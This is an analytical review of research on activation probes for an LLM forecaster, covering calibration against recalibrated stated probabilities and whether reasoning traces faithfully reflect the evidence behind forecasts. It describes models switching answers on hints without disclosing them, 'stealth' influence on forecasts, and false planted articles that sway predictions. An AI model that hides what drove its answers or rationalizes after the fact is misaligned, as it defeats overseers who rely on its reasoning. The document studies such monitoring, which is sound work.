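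The AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758 are practically equal, but the probe and the stated probability may still contain different information, because two scores can make equally many ranking mistakes on different pairs of forecasts. If their mistakes do fall on different pairs, combining the two would rank forecasts better than either one alone. However, the probe's only demonstrated advantage on these questions is a better probability scale, and recalibrating the stated probabilities can also correct their scale.

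### The missing baseline

Sarfati and colleagues recalibrate neither the probe's output nor the stated probability. The comparison is still uneven, because training the probe on tens of thousands of resolved questions already has the effect of recalibration, and the stated probability gets no such adjustment after EF-8B's own training ends.

Outcomes may have shaped the stated probability during that training, if Eternis included a Brier term in the reward as Chandak and colleagues did for OpenForecaster-8B. Either way, EF-8B's stated probabilities have a consistent error that anyone with enough resolved questions could correct. A fair test therefore compares the probe with the stated probabilities after recalibrating them on the questions used to train the probe.

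The paper doesn't report this comparison for forecasting, although its authors had the data. Every training rollout has a correctness label and should also contain a stated probability, so fitting isotonic regression to these pairs would take very little computation. The regression would leave the AUROC at about 0.758. It is uncertain how far it would lower the ECE, but the same method reduced OpenForecaster-8B's ECE from 0.084 to 0.044 on yes-or-no questions. This result matches the probe's 0.044 only by coincidence, but it shows that a reduction of this size doesn't require activations.

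A correction fitted on EF-8B's training questions could be too weak for new questions, but the probe was trained on the same questions and has the same problem.

### Two models without forecasting training

For the GLM models, Sarfati and colleagues trained probes on 11,835 rollouts, three for each of 3,945 questions. They chose the layer and pooling method using 1,930 validation rollouts and tested the probes on 2,960 others, so these results don't have the selection problem of the EF-8B comparison. They selected a mean probe at layer 28 for GLM-4.7-Flash and an attention probe at layer 18 for GLM-4.5-Air.

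The probes reduced the ECE by far more than EF-8B's probe did, largely because the GLM models' stated probabilities were so poorly calibrated. Their ECE was above 0.25, and recalibrating them could also have lowered it a lot, but the comparison is again with uncorrected probabilities. The GLM-4.5-Air probe's ECE of 0.102 is close to the 0.093 of EF-8B's stated probability. Probing an untuned model and training a model to forecast thus led to similar calibration, although the models and prompts differed.

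Outside forecasting, probes have also shown large gains over uncorrected outputs. *Probing Hidden States for Calibrated, Alignment-Resistant Predictions in LLMs* reports that probes reduced ECE by up to 96% on tests that included medical exam questions. That figure is the best case, and the percentage reduction can be very large when a model's initial calibration is very poor.

The gains in ranking are more interesting because recalibration can't reproduce them. The probes raised AUROC by 0.099 for GLM-4.7-Flash and by 0.092 for GLM-4.5-Air, but EF-8B's probe didn't raise it. Perhaps forecasting training led EF-8B to include information in its stated probability that the GLM models leave out. Testing this would require probing Qwen3-8B on the same questions before and after its forecasting training.

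### Answers and probabilities that leak into the reasoning

Part of the ranking gain could come from the text. The probes pool activations from the prompt and the reasoning trace, and models often draft an answer or a probability in the trace before giving the final one. If a model writes partway through the trace that the chance is 0.3, a probe can pick up that number. The probe's success would then not show that the activations contain information missing from the text.

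Sarfati and colleagues cut every trace off before the final answer block, then repeated the comparison without the rollouts that had leaks in the reasoning. For GLM-4.7-Flash, they kept only the 423 of 2,960 rollouts that had a usable stated probability and no drafted answer. On these, the probe's lead in AUROC was 0.055 (95% confidence interval −0.006 to 0.111). The lead may be real, but the data are also compatible with no lead. The small sample partly explains the wide interval, and traces without a drafted answer may be unusual in other ways.

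For GLM-4.5-Air, excluding rollouts with a probability tag in the middle of the reasoning left 1,747. The probe's lead on these was 0.110, with an interval from 0.069 to 0.149, so it didn't shrink. Reasoning length didn't explain the lead either. But this filter is weaker than the one for GLM-4.7-Flash, because it screens out early probabilities but not drafted answers. A probe could still benefit from the visible difference between a trace that settles on one name early and one that switches among three.

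These leaks matter for the claim that the model's activations reveal more than its words, but not for someone who only wants to know which forecasts to trust, because a probe in use can also draw on drafted answers. The paper describes no such filter for EF-8B. Drafts probably don't account for the EF-8B probe's AUROC, since probes that use only the prompt's activations rank forecasts about equally well, but drafts could contribute to its calibration.

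### A recalibrated rival in mathematics

Sarfati and colleagues did include recalibrated baselines in a test on mathematics. They trained Qwen3-8B to state its confidence well, using DCPO, which rewards reasoning and confidence separately. Their probe used the activations at the last token before the boxed answer. They tested it on 580 responses to AIME and AMC competition problems, which differ from the problems used to train it.

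On the DCPO-trained model, the stated confidence after isotonic regression had an ECE of 0.125, slightly better than the probe's 0.143. The paper reports a difference of 0.040 in favor of the recalibrated confidence, with an interval from 0.009 to 0.074, although the two ECEs differ by only 0.018. The probe was better at ranking, with an AUROC of 0.929. The next-best signal, the average log-probability of the tokens in the response, had an AUROC of 0.865. The interval for this difference of 0.064 runs from 0.023 to 0.109.

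In the same experiment on Qwen3-8B without DCPO training, the probe did clearly better on both measures, with an AUROC of 0.894 against 0.752 and an ECE of 0.083 against 0.270. But the researchers didn't ask this model to state its confidence, so the baselines used only token probabilities. Only the DCPO model allows a direct comparison with recalibrated stated confidence, and there the probe was less well calibrated. On more familiar problems, from the MATH-500 benchmark, recalibrated stated confidence sometimes also had a lower ECE than the probes.

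### The same comparison on factual questions

In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared a probe's estimates with the model's stated probabilities on factual questions, a comparison that is missing for forecasting. They took ten responses from Qwen3-14B to each of 1,000 questions in four test sets, and trained a logistic probe on the activations just before the answer. They fitted the probe and the isotonic regression only on questions from TriviaQA, and applied both unchanged to the other three sets. The right half of the table shows the average results on those three sets.

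| | TriviaQA: ECE | AUROC | Brier | Other sets: ECE | AUROC | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.178 | 0.825 | 0.184 | 0.542 | 0.715 | 0.468 |
| After isotonic regression | 0.013 | 0.825 | 0.128 | 0.274 | 0.714 | 0.236 |
| Probe | 0.015 | 0.948 | 0.081 | 0.056 | 0.814 | 0.117 |

On TriviaQA, recalibrating the stated probability with isotonic regression eliminated the probe's calibration advantage. The result was nearly the same for a second model, Ministral-3-8B, whose stated probability had an ECE of 0.020 after isotonic regression, compared with 0.023 for the probe. The probe's Brier score on TriviaQA is better because its ranking is better. On familiar forecasting questions, EF-8B's stated probability already has the same AUROC as its probe, so the TriviaQA result suggests that recalibrating the stated probability might make it match the probe in calibration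 too.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern for Qwen3.5-9B on tasks related to AI oversight, such as fact-checking and spotting deception. Before any correction, a small neural-network probe had the lowest ECE of six confidence measures, at 0.125. After Platt scaling, its ECE was 0.039 and a linear probe's was 0.072, while four measures based on the model's outputs had ECEs between 0.016 and 0.037. The linear probe still had the best Brier score, at 0.184, but the best output-based measure nearly matched it at 0.187.

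Shi and colleagues also warn that a low ECE after recalibration can be misleading. For other models in their study, a correction fitted on several datasets together reduced the combined ECE to between 0.04 and 0.09, but the error within each dataset remained between 0.14 and 0.18. The combined error was lower because overconfidence on one task cancelled underconfidence on another. A user who works on only one of those tasks would face the larger error.

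Probes' raw probabilities aren't always well calibrated either. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tested linear probes on medical statements in different writing styles. The probes' raw output had an average ECE of 0.341, which Platt scaling reduced to 0.135. The low ECE of EF-8B's probe thus depends on its design and training data, and a new probe will probably need recalibration too.

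On familiar questions, the evidence so far doesn't show that a probe is better calibrated than the model's stated probability after recalibration. In the two experiments that compare them directly, in mathematics and on TriviaQA, the recalibrated probability was as good or slightly better.

### Ranking questions and ranking answers

Whether a probe improves ranking depends on how much information the stated probability already contains. Probes gave better rankings than stated confidence for both GLM models and for Qwen3-14B, though the gain for GLM-4.7-Flash is uncertain once the leaks are removed. EF-8B's probe did not improve ranking.

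Xi and colleagues found that such a probe's skill came mostly from distinguishing questions the model could answer from those it couldn't. When they compared correct and incorrect responses to the same question, the probe's AUROC was only 0.650 for Qwen3-14B and 0.637 for Ministral-3-8B, no better than counting how often each answer appeared among the responses. So picking the response with the highest probe score was about as accurate as taking a majority vote.

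The probe also missed errors that the model made consistently. On multiple-choice questions where Qwen3-14B gave the same wrong answer however the options were ordered, the probe's average estimate was still 0.67. The equivalent in forecasting would be a model naming the same wrong candidate in every rollout because the passages all point to that person. EF-8B's results don't show how its probe handles such cases.

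Some of the probe's advantage over stated confidence may come from clues in the text. Xi and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the length of the reasoning, the number of hesitations, the stated confidence and the token probabilities. On TriviaQA its AUROC was 0.858, compared with 0.825 for stated confidence and 0.948 for the probe. On the other three datasets it fell to 0.697, slightly below stated confidence, so the clues that helped on TriviaQA evidently didn't transfer.

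### Questions from new sources

On questions from new sources, EF-8B's probe was still better calibrated than the uncorrected stated probability, but by less. The probe's ECE was 53% lower than the stated probability's on the main test questions, 28% lower on Sky Sports questions and 21% lower on Al Jazeera questions. Its ECE on Al Jazeera questions was 0.140, which is three times its ECE on the main test and higher than the stated probability's ECE on the main test.

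Sarfati and colleagues report that the stated probability ranks Al Jazeera forecasts barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.587, but they don't report the probe's AUROC. Without it, the lower ECE is hard to interpret, because estimates that all lie near the average success rate can have a moderate ECE even if they don't help rank the forecasts. The dataset also contains two more Al Jazeera sets, one of 491 questions from late 2025 and one of 330 from early 2026. The second has almost no retrieved text in its prompts. The paper doesn't specify which set the comparison used, so we can't tell how much of the error comes from missing evidence.

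Recalibration often fails when the questions come from a new source, so a probe could be most useful there. For Qwen3-14B, isotonic regression fitted on TriviaQA still left an ECE of 0.274 on the other factual sets, while the probe's was 0.056. The model answered 73% of the TriviaQA questions correctly and only 26% of the others, but its stated confidence remained high. Isotonic regression changes a stated 0.95 to the same value, say 0.8, on every set, even where such answers are usually wrong. The probe could lower its estimates because the activations differ between questions the model can answer and those it can't.

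This result was robust to the choice of probe. Xi and colleagues took 40 probes that did about equally well on TriviaQA validation questions and recorded the worst ECE among them on each new set. For Qwen3-14B, these worst ECEs ranged from 0.079 to 0.164, while the ECE of stated confidence ranged from 0.436 to 0.661.

On the competition mathematics problems, by contrast, the recalibrated confidence of the DCPO-trained model had a slightly lower ECE than the probe. When Xi and colleagues applied their trivia probe to mathematics, it still ranked answers well, but its probabilities were no longer accurate.

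Forecasting may not closely resemble either case. A harder trivia set mainly changes how much the model knows, which its activations can reflect. News from another period or of another kind can also differ in how predictable the events are, and the model's activations may not reflect that. To settle the question, someone could fit isotonic regression on OpenForesight's training questions, apply it to EF-8B's Al Jazeera and Sky Sports forecasts, and compare the result with the probe's. Until then, we know only that the probe beats the uncorrected stated probability on new sources.

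### What a probe offers and what it requires

A probe can give an estimate before the model has committed to an answer, while recalibration can only adjust a probability the model has already stated. Someone could use the probes for EF-8B's seven reading positions to follow the estimate as a forecast develops. Later estimates may be more reliable. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), probes trained on activations from after the solution had lower calibration error than probes trained on activations from before it, at most layers.

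Probes also work when the model gives no usable number. On one of the factual sets, Qwen3-14B failed to state one in about 28% of its responses, and those responses cannot be recalibrated. Sarfati and colleagues add that a probe takes no extra tokens, though this matters little unless an early estimate lets someone cut the reasoning short, because writing a probability takes only a handful.

A probe requires access to the model's activations, which providers of closed models generally don't offer. Training one also requires a large collection of resolved questions with the model's answers to them, about 12,000 rollouts for each GLM model and 52,000 for EF-8B. Activations differ from model to model, so each new model needs a new probe. Recalibration, by contrast, needs only pairs of stated probabilities and outcomes. Dai and colleagues fitted their rules on 1,917 questions, and the same procedure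 works for any model that states a probability, including closed ones.

### Who ran the experiments

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* is a preprint by two companies with an interest in its conclusions. Eternis builds the forecasting models, and Goodfire sells tools for studying and modifying a model's internals. The authors state that Silico, Goodfire's platform for AI-run research, ran the experiments autonomously with human feedback, and that they reviewed and edited the designs, scripts, findings and figures. Goodfire's product page, *Build AI models the way you write software*, advertises Silico's agent as able to plan and run experiments and return results, so the paper also serves as a demonstration of the product.

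This doesn't make the results wrong, and several of them count against the probes, including their worse calibration in mathematics. But the paper contains discrepancies that independent replication could clear up. For example, it reports an ECE difference of 0.040 between two figures that differ by 0.018, and it gives conflicting accounts of how much reasoning improves the probes' ranking.

As of late August 2026, the Hugging Face discussion page for the preprint by Sarfati and colleagues had no such replication, only a comment summarizing the paper and an automated list of similar work. The studies by Xi and colleagues and by Shi and colleagues, which came out in September and October, provide independent evidence about probes in general, but neither tests EF-8B or any other model trained to forecast.

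## Does the written reasoning show which evidence moved the forecast?

A calibrated probability helps a user decide how far to trust a forecast, but it doesn't show which evidence the forecast is based on. Most users have only the reasoning trace to judge that from. When Sarfati and colleagues added a false article to EF-8B's prompts, the model nearly always mentioned the article if the forecast changed because of it. When they removed genuine articles, 23% of the removals that seemed to shift the forecast left the reasoning unchanged. Random variation between responses could account for much of that 23%.

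### What counts as faithful reasoning

*SIFT* (2026) calls a reasoning trace faithful if the computation it describes caused the answer, and unfaithful if the answer came from something the trace omits or from a different computation. *Faithful Serum* (2026) uses the narrower term "epistemic faithfulness" for whether an explanation reflects the evidence the model relied on. This narrower sense matters most to someone checking a forecast, who wants to know which of the five articles in the prompt affected it.

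Mayne, Kang and colleagues also distinguish explanatory faithfulness, where the text accurately describes how the model reached its answer, from causal faithfulness, where writing the text helped to produce the answer. If a model settled on Svyrydenko while reading the prompt and then wrote an accurate account of why, its trace would have explanatory but not causal faithfulness. So even if a model usually gives the same answer with its reasoning left empty, its traces may still correctly describe the evidence that led to the answer.

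Researchers can't observe faithfulness directly, because they would need an independent record of what produced the answer. They usually test one of its consequences by changing something in the prompt, such as an article, and checking whether the answer and the reasoning change together. If removing an article moves the forecast from 0.3 to 0.5 and the reasoning never referred to that article, the reasoning probably left out something that affected the forecast.

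### Hints in multiple-choice questions

Turpin and colleagues introduced the best-known version of this test in 2023. They added a biasing cue to a question, such as a remark that a professor favors option B. In many cases, the model switched to B without mentioning the cue in its explanation, and they counted those explanations as unfaithful.

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, ran this test on three small models, including EF-8B's base model, Qwen3-8B. They asked each question once without a hint and once with a hint toward each option. The hint was an expert's opinion, an answer placed in the model's earlier turn, or a tag marking the "correct choice". The models often switched to the suggested option and argued for it as if they would have chosen it anyway. The planted answer worked best and the tag worst. Hints also worked better on common-sense questions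 than on algebra, where a model can check an option by calculating. Forecasting questions resemble the common-sense ones, since a model can't confirm by calculation who will become prime minister.

*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length named the cues that had swayed them more often than other models did, though still far from always. DeepSeek R1 mentioned one cue, a pattern of black squares, only 25% of the time. The paper cautions that reasoning models write traces two to five times as long, so they may mention a cue simply because they list so many things.

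*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on graduate-level science questions. Where a hint changed the model's answer, the paper rated 89.4% of the traces as faithful because they acknowledged the hint. That rate may not carry over to forecasting. *Lie to Me* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that faithfulness depends on the task and on how the reasoning is structured, as well as on the model.

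The hint test is less useful for the newest models. According to Mayne and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 began to reliably ignore the cues, and Anthropic stopped using the test with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If a cue doesn't change the answer, the explanation has no influence to disclose. Forecasting largely avoids this problem, because a news article is legitimate evidence that a good forecaster should respond to.

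### Removing one article at a time

Sarfati and colleagues took their questions from the shorter-prompt versions of the test and validation sets. Of these 489 questions, 354 had at least one article in the prompt. For each of these, they made copies of the prompt, each with one article removed and the others renumbered. This gave 1,303 pairs of original and altered prompts, an average of 3.7 per question.

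EF-8B answered every prompt three times at a temperature of 1.0. The researchers averaged the three stated probabilities and measured how far the average moved when an article was removed. For example, if the answers to the original prompt are 0.25, 0.30 and 0.38, the average is 0.31. If the answers without the third article average 0.40, the shift is 0.09. They called a removal high-impact if the shift was above 0.05.

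They measured changes in the reasoning by comparing the wording of the traces. Their similarity score is the average of two numbers, one for the overlap between the sets of words in two traces and one for how well the sequences of characters match. Two traces written for the same prompt also differ, so the researchers subtracted this ordinary variation:

$$\text{change in reasoning} = S_{\text{original}} - S_{\text{altered}}$$

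Here $S_{\text{original}}$ is the average similarity among the three traces for the original prompt, and $S_{\text{altered}}$ is the similarity between those traces and the ones written without the article. A result of zero means that the altered traces differ from the originals no more than the originals differ from each other. A positive result means that removing the article changed the wording by more than this ordinary variation.

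The written reasoning only weakly reflected which evidence moved the forecast. Across the removals of evidence, how much the forecast changed and how much the reasoning changed had a Spearman correlation of 0.215, where 1 means the two rankings agree completely and 0 means they are unrelated. Of the 460 high-impact removals, 107 (23%) left the reasoning unchanged, which Sarfati and colleagues call "stealth influence".

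### How much of the 23% could be chance?

A shift of 0.05 is small for a difference between two averages of three responses. Suppose that repeated responses to the same prompt have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and that removing an article has no effect at all. The difference between the two averages then has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{3}+\tfrac{1}{3}}\approx 0.82\,\sigma$$

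If the variation follows a normal distribution, the share of removals that would count as high-impact by chance alone is as follows.

| Standard deviation of repeated responses | Shifts above 0.05 by chance |
|---|---|
| 0.03 | 4% |
| 0.05 | 22% |
| 0.066 | 35% |
| 0.10 | 54% |

Sarfati and colleagues found that 460 of 1,303 removals, or 35%, were high-impact. Random variation with a standard deviation of 0.066 would produce the same share even if no article mattered. That is a small amount of variation, the same as among the responses of 0.25, 0.30 and 0.38 in the example above.

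EF-8B is far more accurate when an article mentions the correct answer, so some articles surely matter, and the calculation doesn't show that the shifts are noise. But the number of high-impact removals alone can't show that any of them had a real effect.

Sarfati and colleagues expected the shifts to be distinguishable from ordinary variation between responses to the same prompt, and planned to check this, but the paper gives no result. They write that any measured change reflects the missing article because the original prompts went through the same process. But the responses to the original prompt are random samples too, so their average also varies by chance.

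They could also have answered this directly with data from their temperature experiment, which included ten responses at a temperature of 1.0 to each of 296 of the same questions. They could have split each question's responses into groups of three and counted how often the group averages differed by more than 0.05 with an unchanged prompt.

### How much other forecasters vary

Other forecasting systems vary enough between runs that a change in forecast could well be due to chance. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, ran a forecaster built on a 7-billion-parameter model twice on the same questions. The two forecasts differed by 0.06 on average, even though each was the median of five samples. Their system probably varies more than EF-8B does with a fixed prompt, because it also repeats its searches and summaries in each run.

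Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, measured variation in newer models by whether the forecast changed direction. In a comparison on stock questions, 17% of forecasts that pointed one way switched direction when they simply ran the system again. Many of these forecasts were close to zero, so a small change could reverse them.

*CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) seems to suggest the opposite. For each of 6,075 survey responses, it asked a language model for the same forecast three times. About 96% of the variance was between survey responses and only 4% between repeated forecasts. But even with forecasts this stable, the removal experiment would be noisy. Suppose EF-8B's stated probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.3, which is plausible since they average about 0.5 and a fifth of them exceed 0.9. If 4% of their variance came from repetition, repeated responses to the same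 question would have a standard deviation of 0.06, and 31% of removals would exceed the threshold by chance.

Averaging more responses per prompt would reduce the share of removals that appear to move the forecast only by chance. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that averages ten forecasts per question, partly because single forecasts vary so much. With ten responses per prompt and a standard deviation of 0.066, only 9% of removals would shift the average forecast by more than 0.05 by chance. Raising the threshold to 0.15 would lower that share to about 0.5% even with three responses per prompt, but the test would miss smaller real effects.

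### What noise does to the stealth cases

A forecast can shift by chance when an article that never mattered is removed. This can look like stealth influence, because the reasoning trace would not be expected to change. If the removal doesn't affect the trace's wording either, the measured change in reasoning should be at or below zero about half the time. So if 46% of the high-impact removals were chance shifts of this kind, they would account for the entire 23%.

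However, removing an irrelevant article can change the wording of the trace. EF-8B may discuss the articles one by one, so a sentence such as "Article 4 is about dengue and doesn't help" would disappear along with the article. Chance shifts in the forecast would then rarely count as stealth cases, and the true stealth rate among the articles that matter could be higher than 23%.

The 843 removals below the threshold could help decide between these possibilities. Chance can easily produce a stealth case if about half of them also show no change in the reasoning, but not if nearly all of them show a change. Sarfati and colleagues plot these pairs but don't report what share show a change.

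The 460 high-impact removals also aren't independent. All the removals for a question are compared with the same three original responses, so if those happen to average 0.1 too high, the forecast will seem to drop by an extra 0.1 whichever article is removed. If all responses have the same random variation, the chance errors in the measured effects of any two removals for the same question have a correlation of 0.5. A few unlucky sets of original responses could therefore make many removals look high-impact when they aren't.

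Sarfati and colleagues report that their probe's estimate tends to move in the same direction as the forecast in the stealth cases. This agreement alone doesn't rule out chance, because a probe that reads the sampled reasoning can also pick up random differences between responses.

### Changes that word overlap misses

Even without noise in the forecasts, traces with similar wording can contain different reasoning. Suppose one trace contains "The articles suggest Shmyhal will stay" and another contains "The articles suggest Shmyhal will go". These sentences share five of their seven distinct words, an overlap of 0.71, but have opposite meanings. "Nothing indicates that the prime minister is leaving" means much the same as the first sentence, but the two share one of 13 distinct words, an overlap of 0.08.

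The problem is worse in long traces, where a single decisive sentence has little effect on the score. If removing an article leads the model to replace "this makes a change likely" with "this makes a change unlikely", the rest of the trace may stay almost the same. The score would then show no change, even though the reasoning openly reflects the lost evidence. Renumbering the articles, by contrast, changes the text slightly even when the argument is identical.

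A trace can also be faithful even if it changes little when an article is removed. If four articles report that a minister is likely to resign, the model may write that "several reports" suggest a resignation. Removing one article could reasonably lower the forecast from 0.70 to 0.64 without changing that sentence.

The measure of how much the forecast moved ignores which answer each probability is for. If removing an article makes EF-8B switch its answer from Svyrydenko to Shmyhal but keep the probability at 0.3, the measured shift is zero. Some removals counted as low-impact may therefore have had a large effect. Responses to the same prompt also often name different people, so some of the variation in the averages comes from mixing probabilities for different answers.

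These errors also affect the correlation of 0.215. Random error in two measures usually weakens the correlation between them:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_1 R_2}$$

Here $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the reliabilities of the two measures, meaning the share of each one's variance that isn't random error. If both are 0.5, a true correlation of 0.43 would appear as 0.215. The formula assumes the two errors are unrelated, but here the probabilities and the text come from the same responses. A response with an unusual argument may have both an unusual probability and unusual wording, which would raise the observed correlation. The weak correlation is therefore only a rough guide to how closely EF-8B's reasoning follows its evidence.

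### Adding a false article

In their other experiment, Sarfati and colleagues added one misleading article, written by Claude Sonnet 4, to the prompt for each of the 489 questions. EF-8B again answered each question three times. Claude Sonnet 4 also read the traces and rated whether they cited the article and whether they accepted it, weighed it against other evidence or rejected it. The table shows the results by question, with counts calculated from the reported percentages.

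| | Reasoning mentions the article | Reasoning doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast follows the article | 397 (81.2%) | 12 (2.5%) |
| Forecast resists the article | 72 (14.7%) | 8 (1.6%) |

False articles very easily swayed EF-8B's forecasts, but its written reasoning almost always showed this influence. The forecast followed the false article on 409 questions, and at least one trace mentioned the article on 397 of these (97%).

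Newer models behave similarly. Zhang and Stadie audited forecasts made with three of them. An invented event was the stated reason for 95% of the forecasts from a system that searches only once, and the reasoning for only 6% included any doubt that the event was real.

Counting a question as "mentioned" when only one of its three traces cites the article makes little difference here. Of the 1,227 responses to the 409 questions, 46 followed the article without citing it. Of those 46, 36 came from the 12 silent questions and only ten from the other 397.

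The responses that leave out the article are concentrated in a few questions. If each response had an independent 3.75% chance of leaving it out, all three responses to a question would do so about once in 19,000 questions, so even one such question among the 409 would be unlikely. Something about the 12 questions where all three did must therefore make the omission more likely. The article may have influenced the model on these questions in a way that it consistently fails to describe. Or the model may have ignored the article each time, and the forecast moved by chance or because of some other effect of the longer prompt. Reading the 36 traces might be enough to tell which explanation is right.

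Sarfati and colleagues also expected EF-8B to be harder to mislead when it had more genuine evidence, but they don't report whether it was. Comparing questions with and without genuine evidence should be possible, because 135 of the 489 questions had no genuine articles. On those questions the false article was the only news in the prompt, so it isn't surprising that the model relied on it.

### Why 2.9% and 23% aren't comparable

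The rate of silent influence was 2.9% for added articles (12 of the 409 questions on which the forecast followed the article) and 23% for removed ones. Sarfati and colleagues warn against comparing the rates directly because the denominators differ. The first rate is a share of questions, each with one added article, and the second is a share of pairs of a question and a removed article. The rates therefore don't show that EF-8B's reasoning is about eight times as likely to omit the influence of real evidence as that of false evidence.

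The tests also use different criteria for whether a trace leaves out an article's influence. For added articles, a judge looked for a citation in the trace, and one citation across three responses was enough to count as a mention. For removed articles, the researchers compared the wording of traces written with and without the article, and did not require a reference to it. A trace could therefore cite an article prominently and still count as unchanged after its removal, if the overall wording was similar enough.

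The false articles also differ from genuine ones. Claude wrote each false article to push the forecast toward a particular wrong answer, which makes it an obvious thing for the model to discuss in its reasoning. A genuine article may add one detail to a story that other articles also cover. Its influence is likely to be smaller, and harder for both the model and the researchers to separate from that of the other articles.

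A fairer comparison would measure how often the original traces cited the articles whose removal moved the forecast. Sarfati and colleagues recorded whether traces cited the removed article by name or title, but their paper doesn't include the results.

### How far to trust tests of faithfulness

No test of this kind has been checked against a complete record of how a large language model reached its answers, because no such record exists. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) describes all current measures as proxies and recommends using several together. The measures can contradict each other. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* tested several on two models, one of which disclosed hints more often. Most measures ranked the two models in the expected order, but one ranked them in reverse, with a statistically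 significant difference.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that when a model's written reasoning doesn't mention a hint, the reasoning is often incomplete rather than false. As more responses to the same question were sampled, the chance that at least one mentioned the hint rose sharply for a professor's opinion but hardly at all for black squares or hidden tags. The paper's interpretation is that the hint shapes the reasoning every time, but the model only sometimes mentions it. Some omissions are unavoidable, because a forecast may depend on dozens of small considerations and a trace has limited space.

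This defense is weaker when someone uses the trace to check a forecast. If the trace omits the article that decided the answer, it misinforms the reader about the evidence, even though it may be an honest summary. The paper's measurements also call for caution, because its automatic judge was right in only 36% of the cases where it reported a mention of the hint, and it found only 31% of the real mentions. Sarfati and colleagues don't report their judge's accuracy, although a reference to a whole news article should be easier to recognize than a passing reference to a hint.

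Mayne and colleagues instead test how much a model's explanation helps predict its other answers. They show a second model a question and the first model's answer, and ask it to predict how the first model would answer if a detail of the question changed. They then repeat the test with the first model's explanation included. If the explanation describes the real grounds for the answer, the predictions should improve. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics, explanations eliminated up to a third of the prediction errors. A model's own explanation also helped more than one written by another model that had given the same answer, so the benefit didn't come only from reading a plausible argument.

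Some explanations were still badly misleading. In one example, GPT-5.2 justified a moral decision on the grounds that it wouldn't take an active step that causes harm. When the researchers swapped the genders of the people involved, it chose the active step, but neither explanation mentioned gender.

To apply this test to forecasting, an observer would read EF-8B's trace and predict how far the forecast would move without each article. Those predictions would then be compared with the shifts measured in the removal experiment. This would show how well an auditor could tell from the trace how much each article moved the forecast, without relying on similar wording. The experiment would need more than three responses per prompt, however, or the observer would be trying to predict noise.

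### Checking a forecast by reading its reasoning

Suppose an analyst receives a forecast that Shmyhal has a 0.8 probability of remaining prime minister. The trace cites two articles, and the analyst confirms that both are accurate. If a third article, which the trace doesn't mention, wrongly reported that Zelensky had ruled out a reshuffle, the forecast may rest on a false claim that the analyst never checked. Reading the trace may then have made the analyst more confident in the forecast without good reason.

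The experiments suggest that EF-8B's trace seldom omits a single striking claim that changes its forecast. It probably omits weaker influences more often, such as an article's tone or a detail that makes one candidate seem more familiar, but the removal experiment is too noisy to show how much more often. Until someone repeats the experiment with more responses, an analyst should check every article in the prompt, including those the trace doesn't cite, which takes little extra work when there are only five.

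Mentioning an article doesn't prove that it influenced the forecast either. EF-8B discussed the false article on 469 questions but resisted it on 72 of them. The trace usually shows when the model rejects a source, but a neutral summary of five articles doesn't show which one affected the forecast.

For an important forecast, the analyst can run the removal test on that one question. If repeated responses have a standard deviation of 0.066, it takes about 14 responses per prompt for a shift of 0.05 to reach two standard errors. Five articles require six prompts, including the original, so the test takes 84 responses. Detecting larger shifts takes far fewer. The analyst should compare the answers as well as the probabilities, and should also remove articles in groups, because if two articles contain the same false claim, removing only one leaves the claim in the prompt and the forecast may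 not move.

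## Do the activations register influences that the reasoning leaves out?

When a change in the evidence shifts EF-8B's forecast, the output of a probe on its activations usually shifts in the same direction, even if the written reasoning stays the same. Sarfati and colleagues therefore describe the probe as a lie detector for unfaithful reasoning. But this agreement doesn't yet show that the activations register an influence that the reasoning leaves out, because the probe may only be detecting the probability that the model is about to state.

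### Running the probe on both prompts

Sarfati and colleagues reused their two experiments on altered evidence, in which they had removed a genuine article from the prompt (1,303 cases) or added a false one (489 cases). For each of these 1,792 cases, they ran a correctness probe on the original and altered prompts and compared the change in its estimate with the change in the model's stated probability.

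The estimates come from an attention probe at layer 20, with an AUROC of 0.747, rather than from the better calibrated covariance probe. EF-8B's attention probes were persistently overconfident, so a shift of 0.06 in the estimate doesn't mean that the chance of being right changed by six percentage points. The direction of a shift is safer to interpret, because any correction that preserves the order of the estimates also preserves the direction.

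Across all 1,792 cases, the sizes of the probe's shift and the forecast's shift had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.565. The correlation was 0.641 when the direction of the shifts was included. The probe and the forecast moved in the same direction in 83.6% of cases.

In 107 "stealth" cases in the removal experiment, the forecast moved by more than 0.05 but the wording of the reasoning didn't change. The probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the forecast in 84 of these cases (78.5%). It moved by 0.065 on average in the stealth cases, compared with 0.088 in faithful cases where the forecast shifted by almost the same amount.

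### One removal in numbers

Suppose EF-8B answers the Ukraine question three times with all its articles and three times without the third one, and names Shmyhal every time.

| | All articles | Without the third article | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probabilities | 0.25, 0.30, 0.38 | 0.36, 0.40, 0.44 | |
| Average stated probability | 0.31 | 0.40 | +0.09 |
| Average probe estimate | 0.33 | 0.39 | +0.06 |
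| Similarity to the original traces | 0.42 | 0.43 | |

This is a stealth case because the forecast rose by more than 0.05 while the new traces resemble the original ones as closely as the originals resemble each other. The probe's estimate also rose.

The third article may have reported discontent with Shmyhal in parliament, so he looked safer without it. If the activations reflected this but the trace never mentioned it, the probe registered an influence that the reasoning left out. But the second set of responses may also have been more confident by chance, with a few phrases that favored Shmyhal more strongly. If the probe responds to those phrases, its output would rise too, even if the article had no effect.

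### Where in the rollout does the probe read?

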